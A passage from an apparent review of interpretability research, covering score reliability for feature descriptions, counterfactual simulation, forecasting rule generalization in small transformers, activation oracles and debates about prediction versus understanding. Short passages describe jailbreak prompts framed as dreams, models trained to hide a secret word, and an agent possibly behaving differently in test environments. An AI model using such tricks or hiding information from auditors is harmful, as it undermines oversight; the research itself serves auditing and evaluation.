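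Average scores can be much more stable than the scores of individual features. If a feature's score typically varies by 0.15 between draws, the average over 250 features will vary by only about 0.01, if the errors are independent. Chanin (2026) tested one autoencoder five times with different random choices in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The average description score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculated that if two autoencoders were each tested once this way, a difference of 0.016 between their scores would be large enough to be reliable.

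This threshold applies only if the rest of the procedure is the same. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the average simulation score for Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the source of the text. Chanin found that description scores could not clearly separate four variants of the same type of autoencoder. The scores varied more between training runs, and between stages of the same run, than between variants. Even a repeatable score may not measure how good the explanation is.

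Van der Ben and colleagues used the same predictor throughout, so their results don't show how scores may vary between predictors. *C²R* (2026) compared two predictors, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between their scores. It also reports that GPT-5-mini gave the same answers as people 97.3 percent of the time, although the correlation with their answers was only 0.74. This could be because most of the correct answers were the same. Two judges would then agree often even if they disagreed about many of the harder cases.

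### What to report with a score

Two controls on the same test items would be the most useful addition. One is the best score from a rule that doesn't use the description, and the other is the predictor's score with shuffled descriptions. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if the predictor beats the rule and shuffling lowers the predictor's score to the rule's level or below. For fuzzing, Chen also suggests copying the pattern of marks from activating passages onto inactive ones, so that the marks don't reveal which passages are activating, but has not yet tested this.

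The report should give precision and recall separately, because a user may care about only one of them. Someone who uses a feature to flag dangerous requests can tolerate a description that is slightly too broad, but needs to know what else activates the feature. The report should also state whether the inactive passages were random or chosen to resemble the active ones.

To make scores from different papers comparable, van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to name the source of the text and the explainer, and to state how many activating passages they used, how they selected them and how many times they resampled. The predictor belongs on this list too. They also recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting reliability. They advise caution if reliability is below 0.5, or if the top features in two draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

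Averaging over several draws can increase reliability. For detection on Pythia, one draw has a reliability of 0.18, so the standard formula gives a reliability of (10 × 0.18) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.18), or about 0.69, for the average of ten. If the reliability of one draw is zero, averaging won't help, and researchers need a different test or more varied features.

A paper that presents its features as concepts the model has learned should report how features from the same model with random parameters score under the same procedure. A paper that claims a new autoencoder finds better features should also compare it with versions of the autoencoder that have random parts.

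An average over randomly chosen features can also miss the ones that matter most. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders with thousands of features each. In a typical autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and in some autoencoders they supplied over 30 percent. The features that contributed most were harder to interpret than the rest. If an autoencoder has 100,000 features, a random sample of 200 has about a 2 percent chance of including any of the top ten. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend scoring features separately according to how much they contribute.

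## Can knowledge of a model's internals forecast its behavior on unfamiliar inputs?

Suppose every doctor in a translation model's training data is male. A researcher who finds that the model's internal features for "doctor" and "male" are entangled might predict, before testing any examples, that it will mistranslate sentences about female doctors. Lee and colleagues use a similar hypothetical case to illustrate the forecasts they hope for.

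Two studies from 2025 tried to make such forecasts for real networks. One used the known steps of a computation to predict which answers a language model would get wrong. The other used attention patterns to predict which of two rules a small network would follow. Both did much better than guessing. But in the second study, an attention pattern that predicted the network would follow a rule sometimes made it less likely to do so.

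### Swapping one step of a computation

Huang and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In one of their tasks, the model is given a short story and must name the person who appears only once. For "Anna and Ben were working at the café. Ben decided to give a book to", the answer is "Anna". Earlier research had suggested that language models do this by identifying whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then giving the name in that position.

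To find where the network stores this position, Huang and colleagues use *interchange interventions*, which copy part of the network's activations from one run into another. Take a second story, "Carla and David were working at the school. Carla decided to give a pen to". The answer is "David", the second name. The researchers run the target on the story about Anna and Ben, but replace the activations that may hold the position with those from the story about Carla and David. If those activations do hold the position, the target should now answer "Ben". That answer is wrong for the first story and doesn't appear in the second, so it would be hard to explain unless the position had carried over. (The 2023 audit of neuron descriptions used the same kind of swap with years.)

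The position is spread across multiple neurons, so a search procedure looks for a combination of directions in the activations where swaps produce the expected answer as often as possible. For this task, it used 256 dimensions at the last token of the repeated name, in layers 9 to 12, and learned from 10,000 pairs of prompts that the target model had answered correctly.

*Counterfactual simulation* uses the result to judge the target's answer to a new prompt:

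1. Run the target on the new prompt and record the activations that should hold the position.
2. Copy them into the target's runs on several familiar prompts that it answers correctly.
3. Check each time whether the target now gives the name in the expected position.
4. Use the share of successful swaps as the score. A high score predicts that the answer to the new prompt is correct.

Suppose the names in the new story are in Chinese. If the recorded activations produce the expected name in nine of ten familiar stories, the network has probably computed the position as usual and will probably answer correctly. If they produce it in only five, the position is unclear and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

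The expected position can come from the new prompt or from the target's own answer to it. Anyone who can read the position off the prompt already knows the right answer and could compare it with the target's without running the test. If the position comes from the target's answer, the test can detect an inconsistent computation but not a mistake the target makes consistently. For example, a target that always places a city in the wrong country may give that country after every swap and so pass the test.

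### Which answers will be wrong?

The other four tasks were to say whether a price lies between two bounds, to name the country that a city is in, to answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and to obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways that didn't affect how it should be solved but made the target less accurate. For instance, the target's accuracy on the stories fell from 98 to 83 percent when the stories used Chinese names.

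They compared counterfactual simulation with two simpler methods. The first is a confidence score based on the probability the target assigns to its own output. The second is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones from the target's activations, here at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the AUC for six of the ten changed settings, using the best of four versions of the confidence score. Half the target's answers in each test were wrong.

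| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, with another currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Countries, in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries, with unusual examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
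| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement in AUC of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. It had no consistent advantage on familiar inputs. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. But when the currency sign changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned signs of error specific to the original wording.

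Confidence scores also became less reliable as the inputs became stranger. In the country task, the prompt begins with two examples of cities and their countries. When both cities were in Vietnam, the target was 89 percent accurate, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation were tied at about 0.93. When both were in Suriname, accuracy dropped to 72 percent and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

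Some of the advantage comes from knowing which activations to probe. Probes usually work better on activations that matter to the computation, but not always. On the stories with Chinese names, a probe on the activations that hold the position scored 0.806, compared with 0.607 for the probe on the last token. But on a reworded version of the stories, a probe on the position activations scored only 0.665, while one on activations outside the known mechanism scored 0.749.

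The method's accuracy also depends on how researchers score the swaps. With the new currency sign, comparing the wording of the target's output gave an AUC of 0.624, no better than confidence. The 0.856 in the table required extracting the "yes" or "no" from the output, which researchers can do only if they know what form the answer will take.

The exam questions are the weakest case. On ordinary ones, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. With the misleading option, counterfactual simulation scored slightly higher, but Huang and colleagues conclude that their methods don't outperform confidence on this benchmark. They attribute this to the variety of the questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law and share only the multiple-choice format. The known mechanism covers how the target selects one of the options, but not how it works out which is right.

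Generally, the more often swaps gave the expected answer, the better the forecasts were. But this stopped being true near 100 percent, and some steps in early layers passed almost every swap but predicted errors poorly. The network probably gets those steps right whether or not it goes wrong later. Similarly, confirming that the loan model has read an applicant's debts correctly doesn't show that it will compare them correctly with the applicant's income.

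The biggest limitation is that someone must already have worked out how the target model does the task. Huang and colleagues took all five mechanisms from earlier research. They also did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much compute.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each one to label strings of brackets as true or false. The networks had one, two or three layers and also differed in their training settings and random starting points.

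Two rules fit the training data equally well. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening brackets as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. "(())" satisfies both rules, "(()" satisfies neither, and "())(" satisfies only the counting rule. The training data contained no strings of this last kind, but the new test strings were all of this kind, so a network that counts should label them all true and a network that checks nesting should label them all false.

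All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but they gave different answers on the new ones. Most one-layer networks classified new strings by counting brackets, two-layer networks tended to classify them by nesting, and three-layer networks varied widely. Eighteen of the one-layer networks instead classified a new string as true whenever it began with an opening bracket. They didn't use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers, so no accuracy test on those strings would have revealed it.

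To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads on familiar strings. An attention head is a component that determines how much the network draws on each earlier token. The relevant attention is from the end of the string, where the network classifies the string. They call a bracket a violation if the string up to and including that bracket has more closing brackets than opening ones. In "())(", the third bracket is a violation. A properly nested string has no violations, and each of the new strings has at least one.

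A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other bracket, or gives every violation less. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other brackets. They guessed that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

The forecast was mostly right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head labeled more than half of the new strings false. But about a third of the networks that did this had no such head, so the forecast missed them. The networks also followed the rule only approximately, since just three of the 270 labeled every new string false.

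Li and colleagues fit predictors on part of the population of networks and tested them on the rest. A predictor that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay (a training penalty on large parameters) had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for one that used hierarchical heads. But when all the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the first group, the AUC was 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads. Information about the internals was therefore most useful when the predictors had not been fit on networks of the same kind.

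They also tried five general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight and the average position a head attends to. These statistics don't account for violations, yet they scored 0.88 in the first test and 0.75 in the second. The internals clearly contain information about the rule, but the forecast didn't require the researchers' interpretation of the heads.

### A pattern that works against the rule

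Almost all the hierarchical heads were of two types. *Violation-detecting heads* consistently attend more to violations. *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other brackets if it isn't. The new strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so they never end in a violation. A sign-matching head should therefore attend to the brackets that don't break the nesting rule.

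To test whether the networks rely on these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less, as expected if those heads help apply it, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more. The presence of sign-matching heads still predicted nesting, even though their attention pattern interfered with it. Changing one head at a time had similar but smaller effects. Li and colleagues suspect that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to check nesting, or that they malfunction on the new strings.

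Li and colleagues classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings for the forecast, but by their behavior on new strings for the ablation comparison. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on the new ones. When the researchers grouped heads by their familiar behavior instead, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types, so the heads used for the forecast did not, on the whole, suppress the rule. The experiment does show that some heads can be a reliable sign of a rule while making the network worse at following it.

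The ablations reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but often changed behavior on unfamiliar strings a lot. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Someone who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues think the networks may have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

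Their second setting was closer to ordinary language. They analyzed 79 transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that had learned to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences, these were the same word. They are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

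Here the predictive pattern was a head that attends strongly to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network writes the question. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76 percent mostly applied the main-clause rule to new sentences. Judging from the published figures, about 40 percent of the 20 networks without one did so. The head's presence helped predict behavior, but much less than the pattern for brackets did, since about two thirds of all the networks followed the main-clause rule anyway. Ablating these heads changed behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so they were a sign of the rule but neither supported nor suppressed it.

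### Forecasts about answers and forecasts about networks

Huang and colleagues found that activations with a causal role in the computation gave the most robust forecasts. Li and colleagues got useful forecasts from patterns that had no measurable effect on the behavior or worked against it. These results are compatible because Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues predicted how whole models differ from one another.

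Suppose a bank has trained 200 loan models and finds that those with a feature for postcodes usually treat applicants from poor districts unfairly. The feature would be a useful warning sign in the next model. It could be a useful warning sign even if switching it off changed nothing, perhaps because the model also gets that information elsewhere. But the model has the feature no matter who applies, so its presence can't show which applicant will get the wrong decision. To predict that, the bank needs something that varies between applicants and that the decision depends on, such as whether the model has correctly compared this applicant's debts with their income.

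Both approaches are hard to apply to a large language model. Li and colleagues had to train hundreds of networks and observe them on the new inputs to find out how reliable their warning sign was. A developer of a frontier model may have only a few comparable models to learn from. The developer also may not know which rules the model could have learned, whereas the bracket and question tasks were designed around two known rules.

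Counterfactual simulation needs only one model, but it has to run that model on the new input first. It therefore flags doubtful answers as they arise rather than predicting which kinds of input will cause trouble. However, because it repeats the swap with activations from each new input, it doesn't rely on interventions having the same effect on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. The correlation of 0.24 in the bracket networks suggests that relying on this would be risky.

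### Inventing an input that causes a mistake

A stronger demonstration would be to use knowledge of a mechanism to design an input that makes the model fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how it decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, each line has room for 50 characters and the current line already has 42, so the next word, "aluminum", won't fit. The model has to count the characters in the line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the space left.

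Some of the attention heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues found that in records of changes to computer code, these heads sometimes attend instead to the symbols "@@", which mark the start of a section. This makes sense in such records, where the count may need to start from the symbols. The finding suggested that "@@" in ordinary prose would also draw attention away from the previous line break and disrupt the count.

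The model originally gave the line break a probability of 0.79, but when Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the passage without changing line lengths, the heads attended to the symbols and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with the arrowheads that make people misjudge the length of a line. The illusion also worked when they asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

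Inserting anything odd into a sentence might confuse a model, so they also tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these were also symbols from computer code. Pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more, which supports the proposed explanation.

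This study comes closer to what Lee and colleagues hope for than the other two, because the researchers identified the harmful input before testing it. But it doesn't show that the failure would have been hard to find without examining the model's internals. Several of the 180 pairs caused a similar disruption, so someone trying pairs at random would eventually have found one. Knowing what the heads do made that search unnecessary and explained why those pairs matter, but it didn't let the researchers predict how large the effect would be. Most of the evidence also comes from variations on a single passage.

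### Do trained activation readers beat the text?

All of these forecasts required researchers to study a particular mechanism by hand. Several groups have instead trained language models to read another model's activations and answer questions about that model. Comparing their predictions with those of a predictor that sees only the text shows whether the activations add anything.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two earlier methods with the same reader model given only the input text and the question. The questions were about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the target's input. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, the better method was right 64 percent of the time on average, the same as with the text alone. With Ministral, the text alone did better, at 68 percent against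 61. Activations can contain enough information to reconstruct the input, so a reader could be recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

They then trained the target on facts about invented people with invented attributes, which the reader couldn't have known. The target learned these facts, but neither method recovered any of them from its activations. In another version, the people had realistic names, but their attributes had been shuffled so they no longer matched common associations. The reader's answers fitted the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so such a reader could mislead an auditor when the target is unusual.

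Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which are readers trained on a wider range of questions, in *Activation Oracles* (2025). One test used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Their prompts don't contain the word, so reconstructing the prompt doesn't reveal it. The best text-only method in this test was to have the model continue a message beginning "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks. These tasks involve uncovering something that training has hidden, which is useful for an audit but isn't the same as forecasting a model's answer to a new input.

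In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and a decoder specifically to make predictions from the activations of a target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 concepts out of 32,768. The decoder, an adapted copy of the target, receives only these concepts and learns to predict the text that follows. It then learns to answer questions about the target.

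In one test, the target received prompts that would trick it into giving dangerous instructions, for example by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder read the activations from the prompt and was asked what the target was thinking about. For a text-based comparison, the target itself answered the same question, either within the conversation or from a transcript. On the dream prompts, the decoder recognized the harmful request half the time, compared with less than 30 percent for every other method. It also did better than the other methods on average across three kinds of trick, though on one of them it worked much better without the restriction to 16 concepts.

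The baseline in this test was weak because it was the same small model that the trick had just fooled. A more capable model might have recognized the trick from the same prompt. A second test has a similar problem. The target received the answer to a hard arithmetic question as a "top-secret shortcut", and the decoder reported this more often than the target did. But any other model could have read the shortcut in the prompt, and Huang, Choi and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison.

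*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger text-only baseline. The task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon its current line of reasoning, and the baseline was Qwen3-8B itself, given the full text up to that point. An oracle given activations from only the last token scored 1.26 out of 5. It matched the baseline when given activations from about 20 tokens and beat it with 50, scoring 2.10. So activations can add something to the text, although 2.10 is still a low score.

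When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for narrower prediction tasks, the oracles matched simple probes but never clearly beat them. Early in the project, they tried a stricter control, training a copy of the model on the same questions but giving it the preceding text instead of the activations. This copy did about as well as the oracle, but they ran the comparison only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held on every task, oracles would be no better than reading the text for monitoring what a model is about to do, though they could still help to find out what a particular activation contains or to audit different models.

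## Does better prediction show that the mechanism has been understood?

The case for yes comes from how scientists test theories. They derive a prediction that would probably fail if the theory were wrong, then check it. Li and colleagues, who forecast how small networks would judge unfamiliar strings of brackets, apply the same standard to interpretability. They argue that anyone who claims to understand a model should be able to predict what it will do under new conditions.

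A correct prediction counts for more if it was unlikely to come true by luck. Suppose the rule about debts predicts ten loan decisions, each with a probability of 0.95, and all ten predictions are correct. The rule gave that result a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The vague claim about "overall financial health" fits either decision equally well, so it gave the same result a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The ten decisions favor the rule by roughly 600 to 1. *An Explanatory Virtues Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts such risky predictions among the "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

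But if the applicants with heavy debts all live in a few districts, a rule about postcodes also gives the ten decisions a probability of 0.60. The evidence then supports both rules equally, and more strongly than it supports the vague claim.

Suppose, as in the translation example from Lee and colleagues, that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form of "the doctor" in Spanish. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so "active for doctors" and "active for men" predict the neuron's activity equally well. But the first description would mean that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, while the second would mean only that it marks men as masculine. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would show which description is right, but the training data contains none.

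Researchers have had similar disputes about real networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that analyzed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both accounts looked valid.

### Prediction without understanding

The simplest way to predict a model perfectly is to have an exact copy of it. Someone with a copy of the loan model may have no idea why it refuses anyone, but they can enter any applicant's details and read off the decision, for a normalized simulatability gain of 1. They can also predict the effect of any intervention by trying it on the copy first.

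Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss something similar to the copy, a record of every calculation the network performs on an input, which they call the "straightforward explanation". The record is true, describes causes, and amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. They still consider it a poor explanation, because it is as complex as the network, treats every input separately and contains no general principle. They add that it makes no new predictions. That is correct for a record of one calculation, but a working copy can predict the network's output on new inputs, so it is a stronger objection to equating prediction with understanding.

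A second network trained on a million of the loan model's past decisions would raise the same problem, though its predictions would not be perfectly accurate. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by the same two authors, compares predictions without explanations to an oracle's prophecies, which we can believe only because earlier ones came true. A reader who has an explanation can also check whether its reasons apply to the case at hand.

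Prediction can also succeed because of a correlation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with a chatbot's refusals. Suppose the activations *h* in one layer predict whether the chatbot will refuse a request:

p(refuse | *h*) ≠ p(refuse)

It doesn't follow that changing those activations would change the answer. That is a separate claim, which they write with Pearl's "do" notation for an intervention:

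p(refuse | do(*h* := new value)) ≠ p(refuse)

An earlier layer might, for example, detect hostile wording and affect both *h* and the refusal by separate routes. Reading *h* would then help predict refusals, but editing it wouldn't change whether the chatbot refuses. In the bracket networks, some attention heads were even a sign of the nesting rule while working against it. Descriptions of features have the same weakness, because knowing when a feature is active doesn't establish what it does.

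Finally, an explanation can improve prediction without containing any information from inside the target model. Explanations written by other models did this in Mayne and colleagues' study.

### Understanding without prediction

A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because a correct explanation may be too long for a person to use in making predictions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, expects that a full explanation of a neural network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes writing such explanations in a formal language and having an algorithm use them.

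A correct explanation may also predict poorly because it covers only part of the process. A researcher might know exactly how the loan model calculates the ratio of debts to income and still predict its decisions badly, because the ratio is one of 30 influences. Joshi and colleagues point out that when one set of components is enough to produce a behavior, others may be enough too, so a correct account of one set doesn't predict what happens when someone disables it.

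The explanation may also cover only the model, when people observe the behavior of a larger system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model from the system built around it, which may include a method for choosing among possible outputs, a search tool or several models working together. Suppose the loan model outputs a probability of repayment, and the bank's software passes every borderline case to an employee. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not predict the letters that borderline applicants receive.

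A normal test would also miss the shortcut by which some one-layer bracket networks classified unfamiliar strings by their first bracket. Li and colleagues suspect a leftover circuit that the network needed early in training and later learned to suppress, but only on the kind of string it was trained on. Two observations support this. The shortcut appeared only in networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove circuits that are no longer needed. Some networks that ended up counting brackets had also apparently passed through a similar phase earlier.

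Even a correct description of this circuit wouldn't have improved any predictions on familiar strings. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. A gain of zero can mean that the test left out the inputs or interventions for which the explanation matters.

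### Is successful prediction enough?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what theories are for. Realists think terms such as "gravity" and "quark" refer to things that exist, and that science tries to describe them correctly. Instrumentalists think science aims to predict what we can observe, and that a concept is good enough if it helps us make those predictions.

Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They treat the nesting rule as part of a scientific model of what the networks do, and they think it is enough to infer the rule from the traces it leaves, whether or not those traces help cause the networks' behavior. They also point out that other sciences rely on correlations. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to a different tolerance for painkillers without first identifying the mechanism.

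Li and colleagues also do not accept that interventions are always the better evidence. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumors. Cells whose p53 response was already defective are then more likely to come through the procedure, which can mislead cancer researchers. Li and colleagues see no reason why isolating one mechanism in a neural network should be easier, and their own ablations had very different effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings.

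*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* defends a similar view by comparing AI with medicine and employment. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anesthetics without fully understanding how they work, and employers trust people with dangerous jobs based on their behavior, not brain scans. The paper proposes a benchmark on which any method can compete by making predictions in four increasingly difficult settings.

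In a pilot with the language model Gemma-2-2B-IT, a probe on the model's activations fell to chance on out-of-distribution inputs, with a Brier score of 0.501. (The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.) Predictions from features of the model's behavior scored 0.104. This is a good reason to compare internal methods with behavioral ones, but weaker evidence against studying mechanisms, because a probe finds a correlation and doesn't describe how the model reaches its answer.

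Researchers who work with *causal abstraction* require more from an explanation than correct outputs. Each variable in the explanation must correspond to its own group of units in the network, and changing those units must have the effect that the explanation implies. Suppose that, according to the explanation, the loan model divides debts by income and then compares the result with 40 percent. Researchers identify the units that should hold the ratio. They run the model on an applicant whose debts are 50 percent of income, but replace those units' activations with the ones from an applicant at 30 percent. The explanation implies that the model will now approve the loan. If the decision depends on the postcode instead, the model will still refuse, even if the explanation predicted the bank's ordinary decisions well.

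Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and argue that evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. For refusals, the levels are:

1. *Association.* Certain activations predict refusal. This justifies the claim that refusal can be read from that layer.
2. *Intervention.* Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This justifies a claim about the prompts that researchers tested. It doesn't prove that they have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the same change will work against new tricks.
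3. *Counterfactual.* On a particular prompt that tricked the model, a certain change would have made it refuse. This justifies a claim about that one case.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, researchers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which may just be the field's usual wording. The researchers also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. That seems too pessimistic for single cases, because an experimenter can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But the result doesn't show which other parts of the network should have been held fixed, or whether the finding applies to other prompts.

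Some researchers would rather avoid these questions and judge a method by whether it helps with practical tasks that resemble their real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail when the inputs change. Li and colleagues could accept much of this, since they also require success on unfamiliar data.

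The disagreement matters most when someone wants to change a model. A trace that correlates with a behavior can be used to predict it as long as the correlation lasts, but removing the trace may leave the behavior unchanged or even strengthen it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are closer to the realists. They distinguish *behavioral faithfulness*, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the intermediate steps match as well. By their definition, a mechanistic explanation must refer to real parts of the model, trace an unbroken chain of causes and be falsifiable. Among explanations that qualify, they most value those that are simple, succeed on new data and are *hard to vary*, meaning that small changes would make them worse. They also value explanations that use the same parts to explain many phenomena, as when one kind of attention head serves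 several tasks.

They concede that no list of virtues can prove an explanation true, and that virtues can conflict. They also accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose, since someone roughly steering a model can accept more error than someone who must guarantee its safety. This concession brings them closer to the instrumentalists than their definition suggests.

Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they think the first two conditions are incomplete without the third. Both descriptions of the translation neuron are falsifiable, and other researchers could reproduce the evidence for both, but only testing their different predictions about new sentences can show which one to act on. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods and found none that meets all three conditions. Attention maps failed all three, and probing came closest,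 with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. These are broad judgments about whole families, so a particular study could do better or worse.

### Why not just run the model?

Anyone can find out what a model does with a given input by running it, without an explanation. The result is exact, apart from any randomness in the output, and anyone can repeat the run.

Running the model is often the right way to find out what it will do. If the bank has an application and wants to know the decision, it should run the loan model, and the same is true for a test set of 10,000 typical applicants. Running the model is enough whenever the relevant inputs are available, each run takes little compute and the output does no harm.

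Better prediction isn't enough to show that the mechanism behind rare events has been understood. Suppose a chatbot answers a million randomly chosen requests without a dangerous output. By the usual 95 percent confidence limit, its true rate of dangerous outputs could still be as high as about three in a million, or about 3,000 in a billion requests.

ARC gives an extreme example, in which a detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and finding one by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition with about a million runs, three million in total, and multiply the results. This works only if the structure is right. If the three conditions always occur together, the real chance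 is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

Running the model also requires having the input. A bank can't run its model on next year's applicants, and a developer can't try prompts that attackers haven't invented yet. Researchers can at least use an explanation to choose which kinds of input to create and try, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they disrupted a model's line breaks with a pair of symbols.

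Some runs are expensive or dangerous. If an AI agent can make payments, testing whether it will send money to a fraudster may lose real money. A test environment with fake accounts avoids the loss, but the result is useful only if the agent behaves the same way there as with real accounts. Judging whether it will again requires predicting its behavior in a new situation.

Even when an engineer can run the model, its output alone doesn't show what to change if the decision is wrong. The engineer can try many edits and run the model after each, but an explanation that identifies the cause would save most of that work.

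### Rewarding short explanations

A copy of the model gives no predictions that we couldn't get by running the model itself. An obvious remedy is to score explanations by how well they predict relative to their length or the effort needed to use them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do this in their definition of "hard to vary". They score an explanation *E* by

log(probability that *E* gives to the observed data) − complexity of *E*

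and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. The complexity could be the number of bits, or binary digits, needed to write the explanation down, and logarithms to base 2 put both terms in the same unit.

Suppose a predictor has to account for 1,000 of a model's loan decisions. If the predictor is right 80 percent of the time, and knows it, correcting all the predictions takes about 722 extra bits of information. A 200-bit rule that raises accuracy to 95 percent reduces the corrections to about 286 bits, for a total of 486, so the rule saves more bits than it takes to write. An exact copy of the model needs no corrections, but if the model has a million parameters of 16 bits each, the copy takes 16 million bits. Adding an exception to the rule for one applicant whose decision it got wrong saves about four bits of corrections but might take 50 bits to write, so the rule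 is better without it.

The result depends on how many decisions there are to explain, since over enough of them the 16 million bits would save more bits than they add. It also depends on how simplicity is measured, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as an open question. Explanations can rank differently depending on whether simplicity is measured by the number of things they mention, the number of bits needed to state them or the length of the shortest program that generates them. A short description also isn't necessarily helpful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

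*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much effort it takes to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy using an explanation of the network. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the real accuracy.

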